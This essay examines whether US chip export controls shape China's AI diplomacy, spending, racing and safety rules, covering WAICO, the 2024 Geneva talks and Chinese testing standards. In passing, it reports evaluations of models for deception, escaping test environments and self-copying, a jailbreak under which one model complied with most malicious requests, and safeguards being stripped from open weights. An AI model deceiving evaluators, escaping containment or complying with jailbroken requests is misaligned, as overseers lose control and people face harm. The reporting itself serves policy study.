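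Countries can belong to both camps. Kenya is a founding member of both the network of safety institutes and WAICO. In October 2026 China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to a Brussels report cited in Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. The European Union had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

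Washington may do more than Beijing to make the two sets of institutions exclusive. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. If governments have to choose, WAICO, which began as an addition to existing institutions, could replace them in some countries. Safety officials in those countries might then lose touch with the testers in London and Washington who know most about frontier models.

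### Telling denial from ambition

Both explanations predict that China would found an organisation like WAICO. They differ on when it would act, what the organisation would do and whether easing the controls would make any difference.

China's new proposals have not closely followed each tightening, as they should have if denial were the main cause. Li proposed WAICO less than two weeks after Washington said it would again allow Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that it had blocked in April 2025. He also made the proposal at China's annual AI conference, where a Chinese premier would normally have something to announce. China ratified the agreement in the month that the controls on rented computing took effect, but it had signed four months earlier.

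If China had founded WAICO to make up for lost chips, it would probably use it to pool computing power among members or to commit them to keeping supplies open in a dispute. WAICO's stated work is mostly standards, training and open-source models, which would spread Chinese technology whether or not Chinese firms could buy American chips. The case that denial led China to found WAICO would be much stronger if its Council later arranged for members to host data centres for Chinese firms.

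Washington could learn most by easing the controls and watching what happened. If ambition were the main reason for WAICO, the organisation would continue unchanged, as the infrastructure bank did after China gained votes at the International Monetary Fund. But Chinese supercomputing centres might start submitting their fastest machines again, and Chinese laboratories might disclose more about how they train their models. It seems most likely that China would keep its institutions but become more open, because there is better evidence that denial made China secretive than that it made China build institutions. The test would be imperfect, since Beijing might think the relief was temporary and keep its secrets anyway.

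## Whether denial breeds suspicion of safety proposals

Chinese supercomputing centres probably stopped reporting their fastest machines to avoid more restrictions. Critics of the chip controls worry more broadly that Beijing now distrusts whatever Washington proposes about AI safety. They speak of lost trust or a poisoned relationship, but these phrases cover three different reactions.

A resentful government wants to retaliate, so it would turn down even a safety proposal that served its own interests. It would be most hostile just after a new restriction and would soften with time.

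A government may want to reduce the dangers of AI and still suspect that a safety proposal is a trap. It would then ask whether the rules bind American companies as tightly as Chinese ones, and it would prefer forums that Washington does not run.

A government that practises linkage may think a safety proposal is sensible but still want a concession before it agrees. It would raise the chip controls at every meeting and sign once Washington conceded enough.

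Each reaction would respond differently to a change in American policy:

| Reaction | Washington eases the controls | Washington keeps the controls but opens American laboratories to inspectors first |
|---|---|---|
| Resentment | Eases slowly | Changes little |
| Suspicion | May persist, as Beijing wonders why Washington changed its mind | Eases |
| Linkage | Ends if the concession is large enough | Changes little |

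A government can have all three reactions at once, and a complaint about chips is consistent with any of them.

### The Geneva talks

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, nineteen months after the chip controls began. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at their summit in Woodside, California, the previous November. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy under Biden, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unreceptive at first, then accepted the idea because it saw no major downside. Xi agreed to the talks even though Washington had tightened the chip rules four weeks before the summit.

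The meeting lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). A White House statement (2024) lists the participants. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which included Commerce Department officials. The head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, which included officials from that ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the state planning commission.

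Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, agrees with McGuire's account of the two delegations, but the list of participants only partly fits it. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but it also included agencies that write China's AI rules. The American side included the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, so Chinese officials who wanted to complain about them could do so directly to the department responsible.

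The first high-level US-China talks on AI risks had little chance of producing a result. Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, on the morning of the talks, that the Americans expected an exchange of views and no joint statement. American officials had also said they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. On the same day, Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese electric cars would quadruple to 100%, which gave the Chinese a new grievance unrelated to chips.

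Each government's public account left out the other's complaint, which was AI misuse for the Americans and export controls for the Chinese. The White House said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said China had expressed a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The ministry also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. The harsher English version on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), refers to American "repression". Neither government mentioned loss of control, the danger that people can no longer oversee or correct an AI system, although the Americans had come to discuss it.

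Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives a kinder account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He accepts that the meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. Every participant who speaks by name in these accounts is American.

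### Why the talks produced so little

Sullivan's comments are the best evidence that the controls had spoiled the talks before they began. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". The chip controls gave them a recent reason to think so, but Sullivan is describing their attitude to American initiatives in general. Elsewhere he calls them "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk.

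China accepted one such proposal, the nuclear pledge of November 2024, while the controls were in force. Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere and Beijing did not want to differ publicly from Moscow. The pledge required little of China, but a government determined to retaliate, or convinced that every American proposal was a trap, would not have signed it.

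Another explanation is that Beijing used the talks to seek chips. Center says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese were courteous but chose to "play for geopolitical advantage". Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again. If Singer's account is right, Chinese negotiators never had to say what they would give in return.

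Chinese officials may also not have taken loss of control seriously in 2024. Sullivan says they were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, or less convinced that AI would soon match people at most intellectual work, so the most extreme risks seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that Chinese claims of indifference were sincere, because Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and some heads of leading Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up. His evidence shows that Chinese engineers want to reach the frontier, but not that the officials in Geneva understood the dangers of frontier AI and pretended otherwise.

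Later events support Sullivan's account. By 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee had published a framework that names the risks of models deceiving their evaluators, escaping test environments and improving themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The framework is guidance rather than law. Center also thinks that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders speak about them more openly. Washington kept the controls throughout, so they did not prevent Chinese officials from becoming concerned. Beijing could still be worried about AI while also being suspicious of American proposals.

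Poor preparation may also explain some of the failure. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the China specialist Ryan Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two governments had not agreed on an agenda and arrived with different expectations. On his account, diplomats could have avoided much of the disappointment whatever Beijing thought of the controls.

The export controls probably took up time at the Geneva meeting more than they limited what it could achieve. They gave Chinese officials something to discuss instead of loss of control, but those officials considered loss of control an academic subject, and the Americans would still have been trying to interest them in it without the controls.

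The lack of a second round for two years is poor evidence that China was unwilling to talk. Gewirtz says the Trump administration at first showed so little concern about AI safety that the American side would not consider talks. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, had warned a week after the first round in Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend them. According to the Los Angeles Times, the two governments began to explore new talks because both were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected partners.

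### What Chinese officials, scholars and laboratory heads say

Chinese officials have stated their suspicion openly. In his July 2026 speech on AI and national security, Xi objected to "placing one country's security over that of others", as The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) notes. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, warned more bluntly that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

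At the end of August 2026 the same account posted conditions for new talks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, the conditions were that both governments agree on a line between genuine security threats and "mere technological competition", and that Washington prove American companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, says the post also proposed joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could do serious harm.

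A suspicious government would set both conditions, and neither requires access to chips. But Beijing would presumably class the chip controls as "competition". If Washington accepted the distinction, it would have more trouble defending the controls as a security measure, so the first condition could indirectly link safety cooperation to chips. The think tank says the United States has mostly met the second condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. If Beijing still held back from cooperating after the audits began, that would suggest the condition was a pretext.

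Some of this suspicion has a reasonable basis, since the same Americans often support both safety limits and denial. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objects that Anthropic has begun advising Washington on how to contain China's AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for the world's AI developers to slow down together. Believing that AI is dangerous is consistent with wanting China to have fewer chips, but to a Chinese reader, a call for restraint from a company that lobbies for chip controls may look like another way to keep China behind.

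Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, has argued that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety". According to a reply from Silicon Ranch, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she thinks the label makes Chinese researchers less willing to hear American advice on other risks. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* agrees that Americans should not expect Chinese colleagues to support the controls, but argues that research groups such as METR can talk to Chinese laboratories while officials restrict chips. This separation works less well between governments, because the Commerce Department includes both the model testers at CAISI and the officials who enforce the chip controls.

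Chinese scholars who criticise the controls often favour cooperation anyway. One commentary from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) objects that Washington increasingly frames export controls and technology alliances as matters of national security, but calls AI one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation is still possible and says the need for it is urgent. Another, written as the governments prepared to resume talks in 2026, warns that reciprocal restrictions could undermine the talks and finds contradictions in both countries' policies. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has chaired the centre, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were hindering joint work on AI risks.

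The Tsinghua scholars argue for talking despite American restrictions, but Li Yan, of a research institute linked to China's security ministry, is mainly concerned that China should not depend on the United States. Li writes in China-US Focus that an American attempt to create an "exclusive AI club" makes technological self-reliance more urgent for China.

Heads of Chinese laboratories have mostly complained about the controls as a business problem. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company had never lacked money and that its real difficulty was the ban on advanced chips. He made no argument about safety talks.

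These statements show what Chinese officials and scholars are willing to say in public, often to foreigners, which may differ from what they tell their own leaders. A survey experiment could measure suspicion more directly. Researchers could remind a random half of their Chinese respondents about the chip controls, then ask everyone whether China should accept a safety proposal, attributed to Washington for some respondents and to the United Nations for others. If the reminder lowered support only for the proposal attributed to Washington, that would be good evidence that denial breeds suspicion. But the survey would measure public opinion, and a small number of officials decide how China negotiates.

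### Talks outside government

Experts and former officials from both countries also meet informally, in what diplomats call Track Two talks. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) comes from one of the longest-running series of such talks on AI. The Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution began the series in October 2019, five months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List and three years before the main chip controls, and it has continued since.

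These meetings have helped prepare official agreements. One participant told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI would probably not have been on the agenda at Woodside without the meetings. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, makes a similar claim about the 2024 nuclear pledge in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. Experts had discussed both subjects for years before the presidents did, which supports these claims, although participants have an interest in saying that their meetings matter.

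Export controls do come up in talks with China about AI. Sarah Beran, who was Biden's top China official at the National Security Council, told KPBS that the fear of "chokepoints" makes AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, visited China in April 2026 and described his meetings in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The people he met complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting computing power and then about the Entity List, before asking to talk about managing risk together.

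Beall concludes that American pressure is working. He thinks the Geneva talks failed because Washington had no leverage in 2024, and that it now has some. But the chip controls had been in place for more than a year and a half when the Geneva talks took place, and Mythos had appeared just before his visit, so Chinese worries about AI could explain the change equally well. Beall himself calls shared danger a foundation that holds even without trust. His account suggests that Chinese experts will discuss safety before Washington has met any of their complaints, which is hard to reconcile with a firm policy of linking the two.

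The people who attend such meetings are those most willing to talk, so their openness is weak evidence of what the officials who stay away think. Informal talks are also not binding, so Beijing can let its scholars take part without accepting any American proposal.

### Climate, nuclear weapons and Taiwan

China's record on other shared dangers shows when and why it has withheld cooperation. In September 2021 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, explicitly threatened to link climate cooperation to the rest of the relationship with the United States, telling John Kerry, the American climate envoy, that it could not remain an oasis in a desert. But ten weeks later the two countries issued a joint climate declaration at the Glasgow summit. In the meantime, American prosecutors had made a deal that let Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, go home from Canada, as Beijing had demanded. Wang's threat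 may have been empty, or China may have cooperated partly because it had received this concession.

Beijing carried out a similar threat in August 2022. It suspended climate talks, cooperation against illegal drugs and several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Washington introduced the main chip controls that October, but Xi agreed to resume the climate talks five weeks later, when he met Biden in Bali. If resentment over chips had governed China's policy on shared dangers, the suspension should have lasted longer.

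The United States and China were still holding climate talks in May 2024, less than a week before the Geneva talks on AI, according to the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024). Beijing retaliated for the chip controls mainly through economic measures, complaining to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023.

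China clearly did make relief from technology denial one of its conditions for resuming cooperation on drugs. Beijing had complained that Washington could not expect help against fentanyl while a Chinese police forensics institute was on the Entity List. At Woodside in November 2023 the two presidents agreed to resume the work, and Washington took the institute off the list. That concession ended the linkage, but it was far smaller than easing the chip controls would be.

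American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but in July 2024 China suspended plans for another round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. It may also have welcomed a reason to stop, since Washington wanted it to be more open about its rapidly growing arsenal. Four months later Xi agreed to the pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. He was evidently willing to accept a one-sentence pledge that required little of China, but not talks that might have led to nuclear limits.

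Taiwan was the stated reason for suspending both the climate and the nuclear talks. Disputes over chips may still disrupt AI talks more easily than they would have disrupted climate talks. Chips have little to do with reducing emissions, but they are used to train the AI models that both governments fear, so raising them in AI talks would not look like a change of subject.

### Whether the complaints are tactical

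Some former American officials think Beijing complains about the controls mainly to get concessions. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China says it is behind and obtains easier terms, citing its entry into the World Trade Organization and its talks with the Obama administration on hacking, both of which Washington came to regret. If this is the main reason for the complaints, easing the controls would reward a negotiating tactic, and China would raise the same objections to the next American proposal.

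China's suspicion also looks older than the chip controls. Beijing called the 1963 test ban a fraud, and in 1999 it postponed arms control talks after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade. In May 2014, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, China suspended a joint working group on cyber security. Sixteen months later it accepted an agreement against commercial hacking, after American officials let it be known they were preparing sanctions. This is one of the better arguments for pressure, since China agreed despite its grievance.

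But suspicion that predates October 2022 may still be a response to denial. A Fudan University account of the first Trump administration's technology policy describes a series of restrictions on Huawei and other firms before the AI chip rules. By 1963, the United States had already banned almost all trade with China for more than a decade. It is therefore hard to separate Chinese distrust of American safety proposals from Chinese experience of American embargoes in the historical record.

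Beijing's refusal to let its firms import the H200 chip is hard to explain if its complaints were only a bid for chips. An offer to ease limits on chipmaking machines would be a better test of linkage, because those machines would help China build its own chip industry, while imported chips compete with it.

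## Whether denial pushes China to race

Beijing has kept the H200 out of China to give its own chipmakers a market, which slows Chinese AI in the short run. A government that wanted the best AI models as soon as possible would let its laboratories buy every good chip on sale. Critics of the chip controls nevertheless say that denial pushes China to race. Whether they are right depends partly on what "racing" means, because people use the word for three policies that don't have to go together.

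Racing means hurrying to reach the AI frontier before a rival, or close behind it, and accepting costs or dangers that a state would otherwise refuse. Self-reliance means making chips, machines and software at home so that no foreign government can cut them off. Adoption means spreading AI through factories, hospitals and offices. A state can pursue self-reliance or adoption without racing. It could build chip factories for twenty years while testing every model strictly, and a hospital that uses last year's model to read scans does nothing to advance the frontier.

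Self-reliance can even slow China down in a race. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training kept failing, so the company went back to Nvidia's chips, and the model fell months behind schedule.

Critics think denial leads to dangerous AI because it persuades Beijing that Washington wants to stay ahead for good. In their view, Beijing responds with more money and urgency, and the urgency makes laboratories and regulators careless about safety.

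### How Beijing reads the controls

Jake Sullivan explained the reasoning behind the controls in September 2022, three weeks before Washington issued them. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Cairo Review traces two years of restrictions back to this speech. It also quotes a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that democracies block their rivals' access to chips, pull ahead, and isolate their worst adversaries until those states were better off giving up the competition in return for a share of AI's benefits. An ordinary Chinese reader could conclude from these statements that some influential Americans want a permanent lead.

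Chinese officials say they have drawn that conclusion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who in July 2023 accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing the development of others. In September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times described a manifesto from leading American companies as a Cold War manual for holding China back, according to *La strategia cinese per l'IA* (Miele, 2026).

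Washington would have sent much of this signal even without chip controls. President Trump ordered an AI plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Abiri quotes senators from both parties on the need to beat China. The controls probably make the signal more believable than speeches alone would, because they cost American chipmakers sales. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, an American institute, describes a strategy that pairs maximum acceleration at home with maximum denial abroad. He thinks it could produce outcomes far worse than the threat it addresses.

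### Chinese spending before and after the controls

Beijing began paying for a chip industry long before October 2022. Its main instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* connects the second and third of the fund's three rounds with the success of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, and the release of ChatGPT.

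| Round | Size in yuan | Recent American restrictions | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 billion | None on a comparable scale | Wish to build national champions |
| 2019 | 204 billion | Huawei on the Entity List | AlphaGo |
| 2024 | 344 billion | The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | ChatGPT |

The third round was about as large as the first two together. Fortune (2024) suggested that American efforts to hold back China's chip industry could be motivating Beijing, along with the recent successes of Chinese chipmakers. But the second round was already 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, some 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) less than it was. Two rounds are a weak basis for a trend, and the release of ChatGPT could explain the difference as easily as the controls could.

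ChinaTalk argues that American restrictions sped up state spending, citing official action in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Early that year Beijing also set up an $8.2 billion national AI fund, according to Miele. Officials would have needed more than a few days to arrange a fund that large, though they may have expected the new rules or been responding to earlier ones.

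The chip historian Chris Miller, who wrote the AI Frontiers analysis, gives another reason for caution. He expects that SMIC would have received more state money even if it had been able to buy EUV machines. On this account, denial has led China to spend on replacing foreign tools instead of building more factories that use them. The replacement has gone slowly. Miller writes that Huawei's largest source of chips was a shell company that illegally obtained more than two million of them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

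The work of China's spies is clearer evidence that denial has created urgency. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* that the Ministry of State Security, China's main espionage agency, has added overcoming Western technology barriers to its priorities. Officials told them that the ministry had set up a team to help Chinese firms acquire or smuggle chips. Few firms would need that help if they could buy the chips openly.

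Beijing's plans for data centres look less like a response to an emergency. In June 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network. The Standard's *China prepares US295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* adds that local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, though the plan was still at an early stage. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials had projected the same total in January 2025, and calls it "peanuts". The plan comes to about $59 billion a year, whereas The Standard puts expected spending by big American technology companies at more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The Chinese figure leaves out much private investment, but that investment would have to be enormous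 to close the gap.

The government has also tried to restrain the AI boom. Asia Financial reports that Xi warned against overinvestment in AI in 2025. It puts state funding for AI data centres at 24.7 billion yuan in 2024 and 12.4 billion in the first half of 2025, so the annual rate did not rise. In August, Fortune (2025) described official moves to curb "investor euphoria" in new industries. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies run badly. He suggests, on evidence he calls weak, that the controls led some of these companies to buy chips for political reasons. If so, denial increased spending, but on computing power that did little to advance frontier AI. A government intent on racing would presumably have found a way to get the idle chips to its best laboratories.

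The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). A separate plan for the electronics industry followed in September. Its goals include advanced processors and more computing power, with the aim of reducing dependence on Western technology, according to *Planul pe 5 ani al Chinei privind AI și cipurile*, a Romanian summary from cursdeguvernare.ro. The plan also covers satellite navigation, solar cells and smart glasses, a breadth typical of Chinese industrial policy.

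People who say that denial makes China self-reliant often cite BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. China approved a first version in 1994, two years before the tensions over Taiwan that Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting* says contributed to the decision to build it. Those tensions may have strengthened an existing plan, as the Wolf Amendment may have done for the space station. China also did not hurry, completing global coverage only in 2020.

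### Whether Beijing wants general intelligence

American officials worry most about a race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Analysts disagree about whether China is in one. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of an escalating race powerful but misleading. China's official target is to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, and VandeHei links this target to domestic problems such as an ageing population, weak demand and 19% youth unemployment. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. The exceptions it names are Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who both describe AGI as a turning point.

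The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disagrees, arguing that Beijing treats frontier research and adoption as two parts of one strategy, because adoption earns money and public support while breakthroughs give China technology that it controls. It cites a 2017 national plan that called for research on general AI models, a 2018 speech in which Xi urged scientists into the field's unexplored areas, and a Beijing institute for general AI that opened in 2020. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China leads in adoption but denies that Beijing has played down AGI.

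Part of this dispute is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Some of Jamestown's examples fit the second meaning better, such as a contest in Inner Mongolia in which more than 120 companies showed applications of "general AI". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written as an argument between a believer and a sceptic, notes that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, stressed developing general AI in spring 2023. The sceptic points out that an earlier, much-publicised AI "megaproject" spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research grants.

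Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks the ambiguity between AGI and general-purpose AI is disappearing. The 2026 plan lists exploring paths to AGI separately from developing general-purpose large models, so the two terms presumably mean different things. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" because the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI and most official targets concern deployment. In her account, the enthusiasm for AGI comes from scientists and companies who present their research in terms of official economic goals.

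If Qian is right, the controls have steered some Chinese work away from the kind of race that American officials fear. Many American laboratories expect to reach AGI by having AI write code and do AI research, which takes enormous amounts of compute. Chinese researchers have less compute, so they have a reason to favour theories in which it is less decisive. Many of them argue that AI will need robot bodies and experience of the physical world, where China's factories are an advantage and progress is slower. Qian warns against taking too much comfort from this, because Chinese companies are automating software work anyway. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was already writing 80% of its new code.

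Neither side of the dispute offers much support for the claim that denial started a race to AGI. If Jamestown is right, Beijing had the ambition by 2017 or 2018, well before the chip controls, and if the sceptics are right, it still lacks it after four years of controls. The Politburo's 2023 statement came six months after the controls began, but it also came five months after the release of ChatGPT, which is the more obvious cause.

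### Safety rules under the controls

If urgency were crowding out safety, Chinese regulators should have relaxed their rules as the controls tightened. They did so once, in 2023, when they published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in April and issued a milder version in July. Abiri says the final text dropped blanket licensing and an unrealistic demand that everything a model produces be true and accurate. He thinks the idea of a race with the United States helped soften the rules, but acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial because Beijing deliberates in private. Company lobbying may also have played a part, as it can in countries that face no export controls.

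China has added more rules since then. It began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025. A national standard for the safety of generative AI services took effect that November, and an amended cybersecurity law with a clause on AI risks followed in January 2026. In October 2026 the party leadership and the government issued guidelines calling for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. The guidelines also call for faster breakthroughs in important technologies, and they leave the details to government agencies.

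China requires more testing than the United States does, but its tests mostly cover different risks. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical document from the cybersecurity standards committee, the company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample must be acceptable. The company also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of those it is asked. The listed risks mainly concern what a model might say, from challenging the political system to discriminating against women, so a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass.

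Chinese authorities have dealt with such dangers mostly through guidance. The same committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later that gives more attention to loss of control and terrorist misuse. American practice is nearly the reverse. VOA describes it as relying on voluntary commitments and existing agencies, but the leading American laboratories test whether their models can help with weapons or hacking, or act autonomously, before releasing them, and some give government testers early access. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026.

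China has no close equivalent of the American and British testing institutes. The Cairo Review says members of its AI Safety and Development Association do advanced work on testing models, but the association itself has no known power to examine a model before release.

### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories publish less about dangerous capabilities than the best American ones. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against dangerous AI, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, while Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. Two months later CAISI found that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

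The Institute's next set of grades makes it hard to blame this on denial. In December 2025 Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, but so did Meta and xAI, two American companies that had no trouble buying chips. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which may count against Chinese laboratories that report to regulators in private. Still, companies behind the leaders got poor marks in both countries. This is consistent with lagging laboratories cutting corners to catch up, but denial doesn't explain why Meta and xAI fell behind.

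Chinese safety work has also grown under the controls. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged to have testers attack their models to find flaws, and to be more open about risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "yellow lines" that call for stronger precautions and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for abilities such as hacking, deception and copying themselves, and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed red ones. Concordia found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety more than doubled in the year to mid-2025. Paper counts do not measure the precautions companies take, however, and no outside body enforces the pledge.

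### Whether scarce compute cuts safety work

Heads of Chinese laboratories say openly that they are short of compute. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was chips, not money. That remark is somewhat dated, because the company closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan, The Information reported. But other Chinese developers make the same complaint about chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories were putting huge amounts of compute into next-generation research while his own laboratory was stretched just meeting customers' orders. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

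A laboratory short of compute could do less safety testing. It could also run fewer experiments of every kind, which would slow it down without changing the balance between safety and capability. There is more evidence for the second response. Ekonomim's *Nvidia ambargosuna Huawei yanıtı* reports that Chinese researchers have responded to the shortage with narrower, more targeted experiments. Brookings describes how they redesign models to use less memory and store numbers less precisely, which saves compute without requiring them to skip tests.

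Checking a finished model also takes much less compute than training it, so a shortage should not rule it out. Research on making future models safe takes more, but a company with abundant compute may not use it for that. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to controlling very powerful AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team doing this work had never received anything like that share. Managers' priorities probably matter more than the number of chips.

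A shortage of chips may reduce safety more through the way Chinese laboratories release their models. Most publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. This lets a company without enough chips to serve millions of customers still gain influence, because other people supply the hardware. But once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. If the chip shortage is an important reason for open release, denial has made Chinese AI riskier even where laboratories are not racing. The shortage is probably only one reason. Brookings stresses the commercial value of winning users with free models and then selling them services, and Liang has called open release a matter of culture that also attracts talented staff.

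### Whether slower progress is safer

Supporters of the controls can reply with their strongest safety argument, which is that delay helps even if the controls make Chinese laboratories somewhat less cautious. An American company that finds its model is dangerously good at hacking can limit who uses it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but nobody can do that with an equally capable Chinese model once anyone can download it. Each month between the two models gives banks, hospitals and software companies longer to repair their systems.

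The argument depends on the controls slowing Chinese models, which Miller doubts. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the hardware shortage more than they are being held back by it. The most capable models are American, and delaying China would make them safer only if the United States used its lead to take more care. Abiri finds that American companies and politicians have used competition with China mainly as an argument against regulation, even though the United States was ahead.

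Easing the controls is also risky because it would narrow the US lead, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. With plenty of chips, China would also have a better chance of winning and might join a race that its leaders have so far mostly declined to enter. Denial may therefore strengthen Beijing's motive to race while limiting its means, and the effect on safety depends on which changes more.

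The worst case is that China decides late that AGI will settle the balance of power. Qian quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who was relieved in late 2025 that Beijing did not seem convinced of AGI's importance. Ball warned that a state that reaches this belief late has to do more to catch up, making dangerous outcomes very possible. In the Cairo Review's account, a government that thought its rival was about to win might attack the data centres where the rival trains its models. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American laboratories use.

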